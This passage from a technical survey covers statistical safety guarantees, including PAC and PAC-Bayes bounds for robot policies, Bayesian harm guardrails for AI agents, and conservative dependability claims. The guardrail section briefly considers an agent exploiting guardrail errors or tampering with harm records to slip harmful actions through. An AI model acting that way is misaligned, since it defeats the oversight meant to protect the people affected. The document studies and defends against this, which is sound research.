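The policy is learned from 300 of 600 sampled days. The other 300 days serve only to certify it, so the policy can't be tuned to them. For each of these days, an interval MDP learned from up to a million simulated runs gives a lower limit on the policy's success probability that day. Each limit is correct with probability at least 1 − γ. The guaranteed level is the lowest of the 300 limits.

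The guarantee can then be false because the sampled days were unusually calm or because the interval MDPs missed the true models. Schnitzer and colleagues set γ = 0.0001 and want an overall error rate of δ = 0.01. They can't simply require all 300 limits to be correct, because the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 3%, three times δ.

Their theorem instead tolerates a small number j of wrong limits. If at most j are wrong, the policy's true success probability is below the guaranteed level on at most j of the sampled days. For the violation risk to exceed ε despite this, the sample must contain at most j of the worst share ε of days. By the union bound, the guarantee has error rate δ if

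Pr[ more than j of N limits are wrong ] + Pr[ at most j of N days are in the worst share ε ] = δ.

Both probabilities are binomial, the first with probability γ per day and the second with probability ε. For j = 1, the first is 0.0004, which leaves 0.0096 for the second and gives ε = 0.022. For j = 2, ε is about 0.028. The theorem holds for every j, so the engineer can choose the j that gives the lowest bound. The published bound of 0.027 appears to correspond to j = 2. If so, j = 1 would give a lower one.

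A shorter argument gives a lower bound if the engineer uses the same number of runs and the same calculation every day. The 300 lower limits are then independent draws from one distribution. By the one-layer formula, with 99% confidence, the lower limit computed on a new day would fall below the guaranteed level with probability at most 0.0152. If the true success probability on a new day is below the guaranteed level, either that day's lower limit is also below it or that limit exceeds the true probability. The second case has probability at most γ = 0.0001, so the violation risk is at most 0.0152 + 0.0001 = 0.0153. Not knowing each day's exact model therefore adds only 0.0001 to the risk bound, although it lowers the guaranteed level.

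That loss was also small in the drone experiment, which used a model with 4,096 states and 15 wind parameters. The policy's true success probability on the worst verification day was 0.7110, and the guaranteed level was 0.7100. Its success probability fell below the guaranteed level on 0.3% of 1,000 new days, and the published bound on that rate was 2.7%.

The measured 0.3% is about what one would expect, because on average 1/301 of a distribution lies below the lowest of 300 independent draws from it. The bound is higher because it must hold for 99% of samples, including those with unusually few windy days.

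The certificate doesn't show that the policy performs well. In another test, with a vehicle that must stay in radio contact, one learning method produced a policy with the same 2.7% risk bound as the drone's policy but a guaranteed success probability of only 0.0002.

A million runs per day is feasible only in simulation. For a real drone, an engineer could skip the interval MDP and count successful flights, since the theorem holds for any lower limit with confidence 1 − γ. If all 100 flights on a day succeed, the limit for that day is 0.0001^(1/100), about 0.91. With one flight per day, no useful limit exists for any single day, and the engineer can bound only the average over all days.

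### Discarding the worst days

If the worst of 300 days sets the level, one rare storm can determine the guarantee. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow the engineer to discard the k worst days and use the lowest limit among the rest. The level rises, but so does the risk bound, because the sample may now contain up to k + j of the worst days instead of j.

| Days discarded | Risk bound for the drone | Measured risk |
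|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.057 |

Suppose the drone succeeds with probability 0.9 on ordinary days and 0.3 in storms, and one day in 50 is stormy. A sample of 300 days will almost certainly include a storm, so without discarding, the level can't exceed 0.3. In about 96% of samples, discarding ten days is enough to remove every storm, which raises the level to nearly 0.9. The engineer can then guarantee a success probability of almost 0.9 on at least 92.5% of days, instead of about 0.3 on at least 97.3% of days.

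The theorem requires the engineer to choose k before seeing the results. To compare several values of k and report the most attractive one, the engineer must divide δ among them. The same division lets the engineer report two guarantees together, one for most days and a weaker one for nearly all days.

### A prior over policies

For an operator who cares about the total number of failures, the average failure rate matters more than the share of bad days. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar bound this average in *PAC-Bayes Control*, using the same sampled environments to choose the policy and to certify it. They do this with a prior over policies instead of models.

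A simple case shows why this prior doesn't have to be true. Suppose there is a finite list of policies, and before seeing any environments the engineer gives each policy π a weight P₀(π), with the weights adding up to 1. The engineer then allows each policy an error rate of δ · P₀(π). By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ every policy satisfies

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the sample + √[ (ln(1/P₀(π)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N ].

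The proof requires only that the weights add up to 1. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, a policy with weight 1/50 has a margin of 0.065. The margin falls to 0.051 if the engineer guessed well and gave the policy a weight of 1/2, and rises to 0.096 if the engineer thought it hopeless and gave it a weight of one in a million. All three bounds are valid, and a good guess only makes the bound tighter.

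The PAC-Bayes bound extends this to a policy drawn at random from a distribution P, which the engineer may choose after seeing the data. The KL divergence between P and P₀ replaces ln(1/P₀(π)), and the remaining logarithmic term is slightly larger. The guarantee applies to the average over policies drawn from P, so a particular policy can perform worse than the bound.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ground vehicle that steers among 20 to 40 cylindrical obstacles. They gave 50 possible steering rules equal prior weight. After 100 training environments, they could guarantee with 99% confidence that the vehicle would collide in at most 17.8% of new environments, while the true rate was about 8.7%. With 10,000 training environments, the bound fell to 9.6%, and the true rate was 8.3%.

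The PAC-Bayes bound from 100 environments is as low as the limit from testing a single policy fixed in advance, even though the same environments were also used to choose among 50 rules. If the engineer had fixed a policy in advance and tested it in 100 environments, nine collisions would have given a 99% upper limit of about 17.9%.

Making a policy more flexible can loosen the bound even as the policy improves. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the list of 50 rules with a rule with ten adjustable weights, the collision rate after 100 environments fell to about 7.5%, but the bound rose to 22.4%.

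They also flew a real drone, a Parrot Swing, through obstacle courses in a netted area. Using 1,000 simulated environments, they guaranteed an average success rate of at least 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. That result is consistent with the guarantee but doesn't confirm it, because 20 trials are only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 72%. The guarantee covers environments from the simulator, so it applies to the netted area only if the simulator represents that area well.

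### A typical day and a bad one

The guarantee from Schnitzer and colleagues gives the deployer a success probability of at least 0.71 on at least 97.3% of days. Even on those days, the drone may fail on up to 29% of its flights. On the remaining days, up to about ten a year, the success probability has no guaranteed lower limit and could be 0.70 or zero. All flights on a given day meet the same wind, so failures tend to cluster on the same days.

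The 99% confidence refers to the sampling of the original 300 days, which the engineer did only once. If those days were unusually calm, the true share of bad days is higher than 2.7% for as long as the drone is in service. Each new day brings another chance of good weather but doesn't correct the sample.

Once a storm is visible, the 97.3% figure is a poor guide to that day's flights. An operator who can recognise bad weather should use a method like that of Badings and colleagues, which checks the model for the actual conditions before take-off.

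A bound on the average gives even less protection on a bad day, as it did for the customer with a polished floor. In the obstacle experiments, each environment fixes everything outside the policy, including where the vehicle starts, so a given policy either always collides in an environment or never does. Its average cost therefore equals the share of environments in which it collides.

### Weather from a different distribution

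All these bounds assume that the sampled days and the day of the flight are independent draws from the same Q. Consecutive days usually aren't independent. If the weather came in spells of three identical days, 300 consecutive days would contain only 100 independent draws, and the one-layer bound would rise from 0.015 to 0.045. Days chosen at random from many years of records are therefore better evidence than the most recent 300.

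A change in the prevailing wind is more serious. Badings and colleagues found that their drone could meet its specification on at least 90.6% of days when all conditions were equally likely, but on at most 83.2% of days when there was more wind towards the north. The first guarantee would therefore be false in the windier valley, however many days it was based on.

*PAC-Bayes Control* includes a bound that allows for a limited change. It assumes that the KL divergence from the old distribution of environments to the new one is at most B. If c is the average cost under the old distribution, with costs between 0 and 1, the new average c′ satisfies

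c′ · ln(c′/c) + (1 − c′) · ln((1 − c′)/(1 − c)) ≤ B.

In a test, Majumdar and colleagues increased the obstacles' radii by an average of 0.11 metres, which gave B = 0.082. With 5,000 training environments, the ordinary bound on the collision rate was 7.0% for the old obstacles. In the new environments, the vehicle collided about 8% of the time, even with a policy trained in them. The bound that allowed for the change was 19.7%, which was valid but more than twice the true rate.

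The inequality also applies to the share of bad days. If the drone's violation risk is at most 2.7% in the sampled weather, a change of the same size, B = 0.082, could raise it to 11.4%.

B is hard to choose in practice. Majumdar and colleagues knew it because they had specified both distributions themselves. An engineer with data only from the old weather can't estimate how different the new weather will be, so B has to come from judgement or another source, such as a climate forecast. If the new weather includes conditions that were impossible under the old distribution, the KL divergence is infinite and there is no bound.

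After deployment, the operator can at least check whether the environments have changed. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a detector that quickly flags when a sequence of environments no longer looks like independent draws from one distribution. It uses a conformal martingale, which tracks the wealth of a gambler like the one behind a confidence sequence, except that this gambler bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The paper then trains robots to rely on features in which the detector finds no change, for example by ignoring the colour of the table they work at. A drone can't ignore the wind in the same way, because the wind changes the transition probabilities.

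## A guardrail for an AI agent: a posterior used to bound harm under the true model

An AI agent that runs commands or moves equipment meets a new situation at every step, and no sample of past situations covers them all. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail keeps a posterior over models of the world and searches for models that are still plausible and predict harm. It rejects the action if the resulting bound on the probability of harm is above a threshold.

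Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers wants to delete a folder of old backups, and the guardrail considers three models:

| Model | Prior | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the folder | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| A monthly report reads the folder | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| The folder holds the only copy of some records | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The posterior average of the harm probability is 0.0144, so a guardrail that compared this average with a 2% threshold would allow the deletion. If the third model is true, though, the deletion has a 90% chance of causing harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the models to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. The most pessimistic member's prediction is always a valid upper bound on the harm probability, but a large committee will nearly always have a member who predicts disaster. They use the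 posterior to decide which members the guardrail can ignore.

### Independent observations

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail multiplies each model's posterior weight by its harm probability. It then uses the harm probability of the model with the largest product as the bound. Here the products are 0.0009, 0.0045 and 0.0090, so the third model's harm probability, 0.9, is the bound, and the guardrail rejects the deletion.

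The theorem assumes a countable list of distinct models that includes the true model M with a positive prior weight. With probability 1, the bound is then at least the true harm probability once the guardrail has seen some number N of observations. The proof starts from a classical result by Doob, which implies that the posterior concentrates on M, so that M eventually has the largest weight. Write w for a model's posterior weight, h for its harm probability and m for the model that the rule picks. Then

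w(M)·h(m) ≥ w(m)·h(m) ≥ w(M)·h(M).

The left inequality holds because M has the largest weight, and the right one because m has the largest product. Dividing by w(M) gives h(m) ≥ h(M).

The theorem doesn't give the size of N, and the engineer can't tell from the data whether the guardrail has reached it. N can be large when models make similar predictions. If a robot slips with probability 0.02 and a rival model puts the probability at 0.03, each step raises the log-odds of the true model over the rival by only about 0.0019 on average. A rival that starts with 100 times the true model's prior weight would keep the higher posterior weight for about 2,400 steps.

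If the prior gives the true model no weight, the posterior may never converge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two candidate models, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The log-odds between the models follow a random walk, so the posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one wrong model and near-certainty in the other.

### Why the true model keeps some weight

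An agent chooses its actions based on what it has seen, so its observations usually aren't independent. The result for dependent data comes from a fact that also connects Bayesian posteriors with confidence sets.

Let P₀(m) be the prior weight or density of model m, and Pₜ(m) its posterior after t observations. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two is

Rₜ(m) = P₀(m)/Pₜ(m) = Zₜ/Lₜ(m),

where Lₜ(m) is the probability that m gives to the data and Zₜ is the average of that probability over the prior. Every model's ratio starts at 1. It rises when the data count against the model.

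Now consider the ratio for the true model M. Let p(z) be the probability that M gives to the next observation z, given everything so far, and let p̄(z) be the posterior's average prediction for z. Observing z multiplies the ratio by p̄(z)/p(z). Since z really does occur with probability p(z), the expected factor is

Σ p(z) · p̄(z)/p(z) = Σ p̄(z) = 1.

The expected next value of the ratio therefore equals its current value. A process with this property is a martingale, and this one is never negative and has mean 1. (If M rules out an observation that other models allow, the expected factor is below 1, which only helps.)

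The gambler who bet against candidate slip probabilities in the corridor was using the same ratio, because betting with the posterior's predictions makes the gambler's money equal to Rₜ. Ville's inequality therefore applies again, and the chance that the true model's ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 1/δ would expect to profit from a fair game. Let Cₜ be the set of models whose ratio is below 1/δ after t observations. Then

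Pr[ M ∈ Cₜ for every t | M ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The sets Cₜ are a confidence sequence, even though the engineer computed them from a prior and a posterior. Their guarantee is conditional on the true model and holds for every true model with positive prior weight or density. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) prove this in general in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* and warn readers not to interpret the sets as credible intervals.

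### One thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, and the engineer starts from a uniform prior on its failure probability q. The prior density is 1 and the posterior density is 1,001(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. With δ = 0.05, the set keeps every q with

1/[1,001(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰] < 20,

which gives an upper limit of about 0.0099. The confidence bound for a fixed sample of 1,000 trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.0030, and the 95% credible bound is almost identical.

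Unlike the fixed-sample bound, the larger limit stays valid however often the engineer looks at the results. If a regulator approves a system as soon as its ordinary 95% upper limit falls below 1%, a system that fails exactly 1% of the time has about an 11% chance of passing within 773 trials. With the ratio set, that chance stays at or below 5% however long testing continues. But the system then needs about 3,700 clean trials, instead of 1,000, to bring the limit down to 0.0030.

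The credible bound also doesn't change with the stopping rule, but it depends on the prior being reasonable. The table compares the uniform prior with Beta(1, 9999), the prior of an engineer who expects about one failure in 10,000 trials.

| Prior | Failures in 1,000 trials | 95% credible bound | Upper limit of the ratio set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0099 |
| Optimistic | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0031 |
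| Uniform | 3 | 0.0077 | 0.0164 |
| Optimistic | 3 | 0.0007 | 0.0169 |

If the true failure probability is 0.003, three failures is a typical result. The optimistic engineer's credible bound is then less than a quarter of the true value, while the ratio set still contains the true value and has almost the same upper limit as under the uniform prior. When the optimism is justified and there are no failures, the set's upper limit falls by two-thirds. This agrees with Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, who find that an accurate prior gives the narrowest sets and that a risky one widens them relatively little. They suggest a uniform prior for anyone who has no idea what the true value is.

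The result doesn't apply if the prior gives the true model zero weight, because the posterior weight is then also zero and the ratio is undefined. If someone thinks of such a model and suspects it is true, an engineer can still test it by computing Zₜ/Lₜ directly, because the martingale argument doesn't use the model's own prior weight.

### Choosing which models to keep

Ville's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. Bengio and colleagues use this to choose which models the guardrail checks. They sort the models by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the models above it. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true model at every step. The highest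 harm probability in the set then bounds the harm probability under the true model at every step and for every action, so an agent can't defeat the bound by searching for an action that the guardrail misjudges.

In the backup example, an α just below 0.005 gives 95% confidence whichever of the three models is true. The set then contains all three, and the bound is 0.9. Raising α to 0.05 removes the third model and lowers the bound to 0.05, but if the third model is true, the theorem allows an error rate of more than 50%. The engineer therefore has to judge how small the true model's prior weight could be. The ratio set doesn't require this judgement, because it compares each model's posterior weight with that model's prior weight.

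However, when the list of models is rich, the ratio set can make the guardrail reject every action. For each action, the list may contain a model that agrees with the true one about everything observed so far but predicts that taking that action next will be a disaster. Such a model fits the data as well as the true model does, so it has the same ratio and stays in the set for as long as the true model does.

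The cut-off α can remove these models if their prior weight is low enough, but an α small enough to keep the guarantee removes few of them. Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit in a model's description, and the true model takes 100 bits. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even when the true model has nearly all the posterior weight, the set then keeps models that fit equally well and have descriptions up to about 104 bits longer than the true model's. Those extra bits may be enough to add an exception for one particular action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

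The data also can't distinguish a model of actual harm from a model of recorded harm while the records are accurate. Both models make the same predictions, so their relative weights stay the same as in the prior. If someone tampers with the records, the evidence starts to favour the wrong model. A small enough α keeps both models in the set until then, so the guardrail can reject the first attempt at tampering, provided that the true model counts tampering as harm.

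### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and the agent has to learn which features affect the average reward. This gives 1,024 candidate models with equal prior weight. If a reward exceeds a set level, the game explodes and ends. The agent prefers high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. Each game lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every action.

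Over 10,000 games, the guardrail for dependent data rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions the game violates, was also very cautious.

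The theorem guarantees a valid bound with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is informative only when α is below about 0.001. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005. In a separate test without a guardrail, larger values of α still gave bounds that exceeded the true harm probability much more often than the theorem requires, mostly because of the safer actions. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low.

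Even a guardrail that used the true model allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion in 93% of games. To keep the risk over a whole game at 10%, the threshold for each action would have to be about 0.4%.

### A guarantee that stays within the posterior

Other work uses a credible set and makes no claim about error rates under a fixed true model. Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, study physical systems whose stored energy the engineer has to learn from data. They call a set of states (1 − η)-Bayesian forward invariant if, from any starting point inside it,

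Pr[ the system stays in the set forever | D ] ≥ 1 − η.

A safety filter uses a barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter changes the controller's command as little as possible while keeping the barrier function at or above zero under every model in a credible set. The system then stays safe under all of these models, so the posterior probability of safety is at least the probability of the credible set. Leung and Paré use one credible set for the energy and another for the system's motion, and add the two error rates. With a 5% error rate for each, the guaranteed probability of safety is 90%.

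The proof requires the credible set only to hold enough posterior probability. If the engineer used the ratio set instead and found a command that is safe for every model in it, the same argument would give a confidence statement. The filter would usually have to be more cautious and might find no acceptable command.

Leung and Paré checked their guarantee on a simulated mass and spring. They used the same true system in every trial, but each time drew new measurement noise, learned the energy from 20 observations and counted violations. Violations became more common as the allowed error rates increased, and depended more on the error rate for the energy than on the one for the motion. More training data reduced them. This experiment measures how often the method fails for one fixed system. A posterior guarantee doesn't limit that rate, so good results would be evidence that the prior suits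 this spring.

### Computing the posterior

The bandit's 1,024 models are few enough to list. With 40 features there would be about a trillion, and a realistic model of a company's servers can't be chosen from a list. Engineers can often estimate a posterior average from a modest number of samples, but the bound depends on finding the most pessimistic plausible model, which may rarely appear in the samples. Even with exact posterior samples, the guardrail would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a model with a weight of 1%, and about 60,000 for a weight of 0.00005, roughly the cut-off in the bandit. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior and search for cautious models, but they acknowledge that finding the set of plausible models is much harder than approximating the posterior.

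Approximation also weakens the theorem. If the computed weight of the true model might be ten times too low, the engineer can compensate by dividing α by ten, but the guardrail will then reject more actions. For a rich class of models, though, nobody knows how large the error is. An agent that proposes many actions can also exploit the errors, even by accident. If an approximate guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

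Later versions of the proposal rely more heavily on the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own and can serve as a guardrail for another AI. The Scientist AI's conditional probabilities are undefined when a question's premise has zero probability, so the paper suggests rejecting questions with very improbable premises.

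*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this design further. Its guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. The guardrail uses the posterior's overall prediction instead of the most pessimistic plausible model, and the safety guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the true model. The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, but the bound is a product of two quantities that can't be computed directly in practice. The argument also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. It leaves open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to identify the relevant hazards. The 2024 theorem for dependent data therefore gives the stronger guarantee, but it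 is harder to put into practice.

Current guardrails for language-model agents use a language model, rather than a posterior, to predict an action's consequences. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in two environments. When the guardrail could block actions, compliance with safety rules in office-style computer tasks improved for all four models. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks confirmed as both successful and safe rose for only one model, from 20% to 33%. Blocking used about six times as many tokens in the computer tasks and three times as many in the household tasks. Predictions also became less reliable further ahead, which is a particular problem for actions like deleting a backup, whose harm may appear only months later when somebody needs the file.

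## Combining the statements into one bound on failure

Someone about to switch a system on wants to know how likely the next run is to fail. A guarantee usually gives two numbers: a bound on the failure probability, and a confidence level or posterior probability for that bound. People can easily forget the second number and treat the bound as the true failure probability. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a case from the early 1990s. The software that shuts down Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in the stricter figure made it safe to treat the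 looser one as true.

### Counting the doubt as failure

Suppose an assessor has a posterior probability of 1 − x that the failure probability f(M) is at most y. The chance that the next run fails is the average of f(M) over the posterior. If the assessor can't state anything else about the posterior, the worst case puts weight 1 − x at y and weight x at 1, a system that always fails. The average is then

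y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

For a claim of 0.001 that rests on a bound of 0.0001, x can be at most 0.0009/0.9999, so the assessor needs about 99.91% confidence in the bound. With 99% confidence, the worst-case chance of failure is 0.0101, about ten times the claim. Since the formula is symmetric in x and y, the result is never lower than x, however strict the bound is.

With a flat prior, the corridor robot had a 95% posterior probability of failing in at most 27% of runs. The formula turns this into an upper bound of 0.31 on the chance of failure, although the average over the full posterior was only 0.136. A deployer who accepts the whole prior should use the average, since the formula is for one who accepts the 95% statement but not the rest of the posterior.

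Combining the statements also helps an engineer choose between a strong claim held with less confidence and a weaker claim held with more, a choice that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes. If the engineer is 95% confident that a system never fails, the worst-case chance of failure is 5%. If the engineer is 98% confident that it fails in at most 1% of runs, the worst-case chance is 3%, so the weaker claim gives the better bound.

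### What clean operation adds

A single success rules out a system that always fails. Bishop and colleagues prove that after n demands without a failure, the worst prior still has two points, with weight 1 − x at y and weight x at some higher value z. The worst z is close to 1/(n + 1), because a system with a much higher chance of failure would probably have failed already, and one with a lower chance is less likely to fail on the next demand. The table gives their worst-case chance of failure on the next demand for y = 0.0005.

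| Clean demands | 90% prior confidence | 99% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

The doubt adds roughly x/(1 − x) divided by 2.7n to the bound, so the first few dozen demands remove most of it. The bound never falls below y, just as the bound from conservative Bayesian inference could not fall below the engineering goal for autonomous vehicles. An assessor can remove this limit by giving some probability to the system having no faults. If half of the assessor's prior is on a perfect system and the confidence in y is still 99%, 1,000 failure-free demands lower the bound to 0.00019. Bishop and colleagues think that, for a very simple system, experts could defend such a belief more easily than a precise probability of tiny but non-zero failure rates.

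Two of the same researchers and a colleague later applied this reasoning to doubt about safety arguments themselves. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a claim that a system fails at most once in a billion demands. If the claim has a 99% chance of being right, and the system fails at most once in 1,000 demands when the claim is wrong, the bound on the next demand is

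0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

This is 10,000 times the original claim, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt, so proving an even lower failure rate with the same confidence would barely reduce it. Accident-free operation reduces it too slowly to meet such strict targets quickly. An assessor who is 80% confident in a bound of 10⁻⁵ needs about 1,000 accident-free demands before the worst-case chance of an accident on the next one falls to 10⁻⁴.

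*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) recommends backup claims, which limit how bad the system can be if the main claim is wrong. In its example, 90% of new airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10% have one of 10⁻², so a passenger on a new model accepts a risk of about 10⁻³. If a separate argument proved that no model is worse than 10⁻⁴, the risk would drop to about 10⁻⁵. The backup claim stops helping after roughly 10,000 accident-free flights, because that record alone makes an accident probability above 10⁻⁴ unlikely enough.

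### What a certificate gives

A frequentist certificate has an error rate δ but no posterior probability, so its δ can't take the place of x. Suppose a company deploys a system only if its certified bound is at most b. If the true failure probability is at most b, the chance that the company deploys the system and the next run then fails is at most b · Pr(deployed). If the true failure probability is above b, the company deploys the system only when the certified bound is false, which has probability at most δ. In either case,

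Pr(deployed and fails) ≤ b · Pr(deployed) + δ.

The inequality still holds after averaging over any mix of candidate systems. Dividing by Pr(deployed), the share of candidates that the company deploys, gives

Pr(fails given deployed) ≤ b + δ/Pr(deployed).

With b = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.07 if the company deploys 80% of its candidates and 0.51 if it deploys 10%. If it deploys fewer than 5%, the certificates guarantee nothing about the systems in use.

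The new-environment statement adds a term ε, the share of environments in which the policy may miss its stated level, as in the drone's two-layer guarantee. The bound becomes b + ε + δ/Pr(deployed).

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured the effect of dividing by Pr(deployed). Their method selects recorded robot runs as training data and certifies, with δ = 0.1, that at most a quarter of the selected runs are unsafe. They repeated the calibration 2,000 times for each task and setting, and the chance of issuing a false certificate never exceeded 0.078. But for one simulated robot, whose records contained no selection that met this limit on unsafe runs, the method issued a certificate in less than 1% of repetitions, and all of those certificates were false. They therefore recommend reporting an estimate of how often the method issues certificates, together with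 δ divided by that rate. For a navigation task with a rate of 0.66, the result is 0.15.

### Screening a thousand policies

Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate policies, of which 950 are unsafe. Each test certifies an unsafe policy 5% of the time and a safe one 80% of the time. On average, 47.5 unsafe policies and 40 safe ones are certified, so about 54% of the certified policies are unsafe, even though the tests have the 5% error rate that the company asked for. If only half of the candidates were unsafe, the same tests would certify an average of 25 unsafe policies and 400 safe ones, and about 6% of the certified policies would be unsafe.

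The company can protect itself by dividing the error rate among the candidates. *StreamLTT* (2026) includes a proof that if each of M candidates gets an error rate of δ/M, the chance of certifying any unsafe policy is at most δ, so the company may choose among the certified ones however it likes. For 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, each test needs an error rate of 0.00005. To show that a policy fails in less than 1% of runs, this takes 986 clean runs instead of 299. *SafeRestore* (2026) applies the same reasoning to five separately certified policies with δ = 0.10, where free choice among those that pass could raise the error rate to 0.50. The alternatives it lists include fixing one policy in advance and collecting a fresh certification sample after the choice. (Bounds from a single interval MDP already hold for all policies together, so they don't need this correction.)

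A correct posterior already accounts for the screening, because the company decides whether to deploy based on the data D, and the posterior is conditional on D. If the posterior doubt is at most x for every data set that leads to deployment, then on average at most a share x of the deployed policies are unsafe. In the example, after a policy passes once, a Bayesian who knows that 95% of candidates are unsafe puts the probability that it is unsafe at 54%, and so doesn't deploy it. A second independent pass lowers this probability to 6.9%, and a third lowers it to 0.5%.

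This protection fails if the prior is wrong. An engineer who believes that only half of the candidates are unsafe will calculate a 5.9% probability that a policy is unsafe after it passes one test, when 54% of such policies are unsafe. After three passes, the engineer's figure is 0.02% and the true share is 0.5%. More tests shrink both numbers, but the engineer's odds stay too low by a factor of 19 because each result multiplies the estimated and correct odds by the same factor.

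### From coverage to posterior probability

Confidence and posterior probability can differ widely for one data set, but they are linked on average. Let C(D) be a confidence set that misses the true model with probability at most δ, whatever that model is. Choose any prior, and let h(D) be the posterior probability that the true model lies outside C(D). Now imagine drawing a model from the prior and then data from the model. For each model, the set misses with probability at most δ, so the overall chance of a miss is also at most δ. Grouping the same misses by data set instead of by model gives

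E[ h(D) ] = Pr[ M is not in C(D) ] ≤ δ.

The average posterior miss probability is therefore at most δ under every prior. Since h(D) is never negative, Markov's inequality limits how often it can be large:

Pr[ h(D) > √δ ] ≤ √δ.

The probability here is prior-predictive, meaning it is taken over data generated by the engineer's own prior. For δ = 0.05, the result is weak, because the posterior miss probability can exceed 22% in up to 22% of data sets. For δ = 0.0001, both figures are 1%. An engineer who wants to read a confidence level as an approximate posterior probability, without choosing a prior, therefore needs a much smaller δ.

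In the corridor, two slips in 100 steps gave a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.0616 on the slip probability. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the true value exceeds this limit is 4.8%. It is over 99% for an engineer who started with a Beta(20, 80) prior and so expected one slip every five steps on average. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because under that engineer's prior the probability of two or fewer slips was about 1 in 40,000.

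Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, use this link for transition models. They study an agent that starts each episode by drawing one MDP from its posterior and then follows the best policy for it. Given the data, the drawn model and the true one have the same distribution, so a confidence set built from those data is equally likely to exclude either one. This holds for any joint prior, even one in which every transition probability is correlated with every other. As a check, an engineer can estimate h(D) by the share of posterior draws that fall outside the confidence set. A high share means that the prior conflicts with the data.

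The converse also holds only on average. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* proves that credible intervals have the right frequentist coverage when averaged over the prior, but their coverage at a particular model may be close to zero. The optimistic engineer in the guardrail example used the prior Beta(1, 9999) for a system's failure probability. If the true value is 0.003, the engineer's 95% credible bound after 1,000 trials reaches it only if the system fails at least 24 times. The expected number of failures is three, so the bound is almost always too low. The average coverage is still correct because the prior puts a total weight of only about 10⁻¹³ on failure probabilities of 0.003 or more.

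When the unknown is a whole curve, coverage can fall to zero as data accumulate, which happened with the step-function prior. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) notes that this can happen even with standard Gaussian priors. According to *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018), priors that expect too smooth a curve lead to "disastrous" coverage, while priors that expect too rough a curve give very conservative sets. For a safety claim, it is therefore better to use a prior that expects too rough a curve than one that expects too smooth a curve.

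### One model error, many missions

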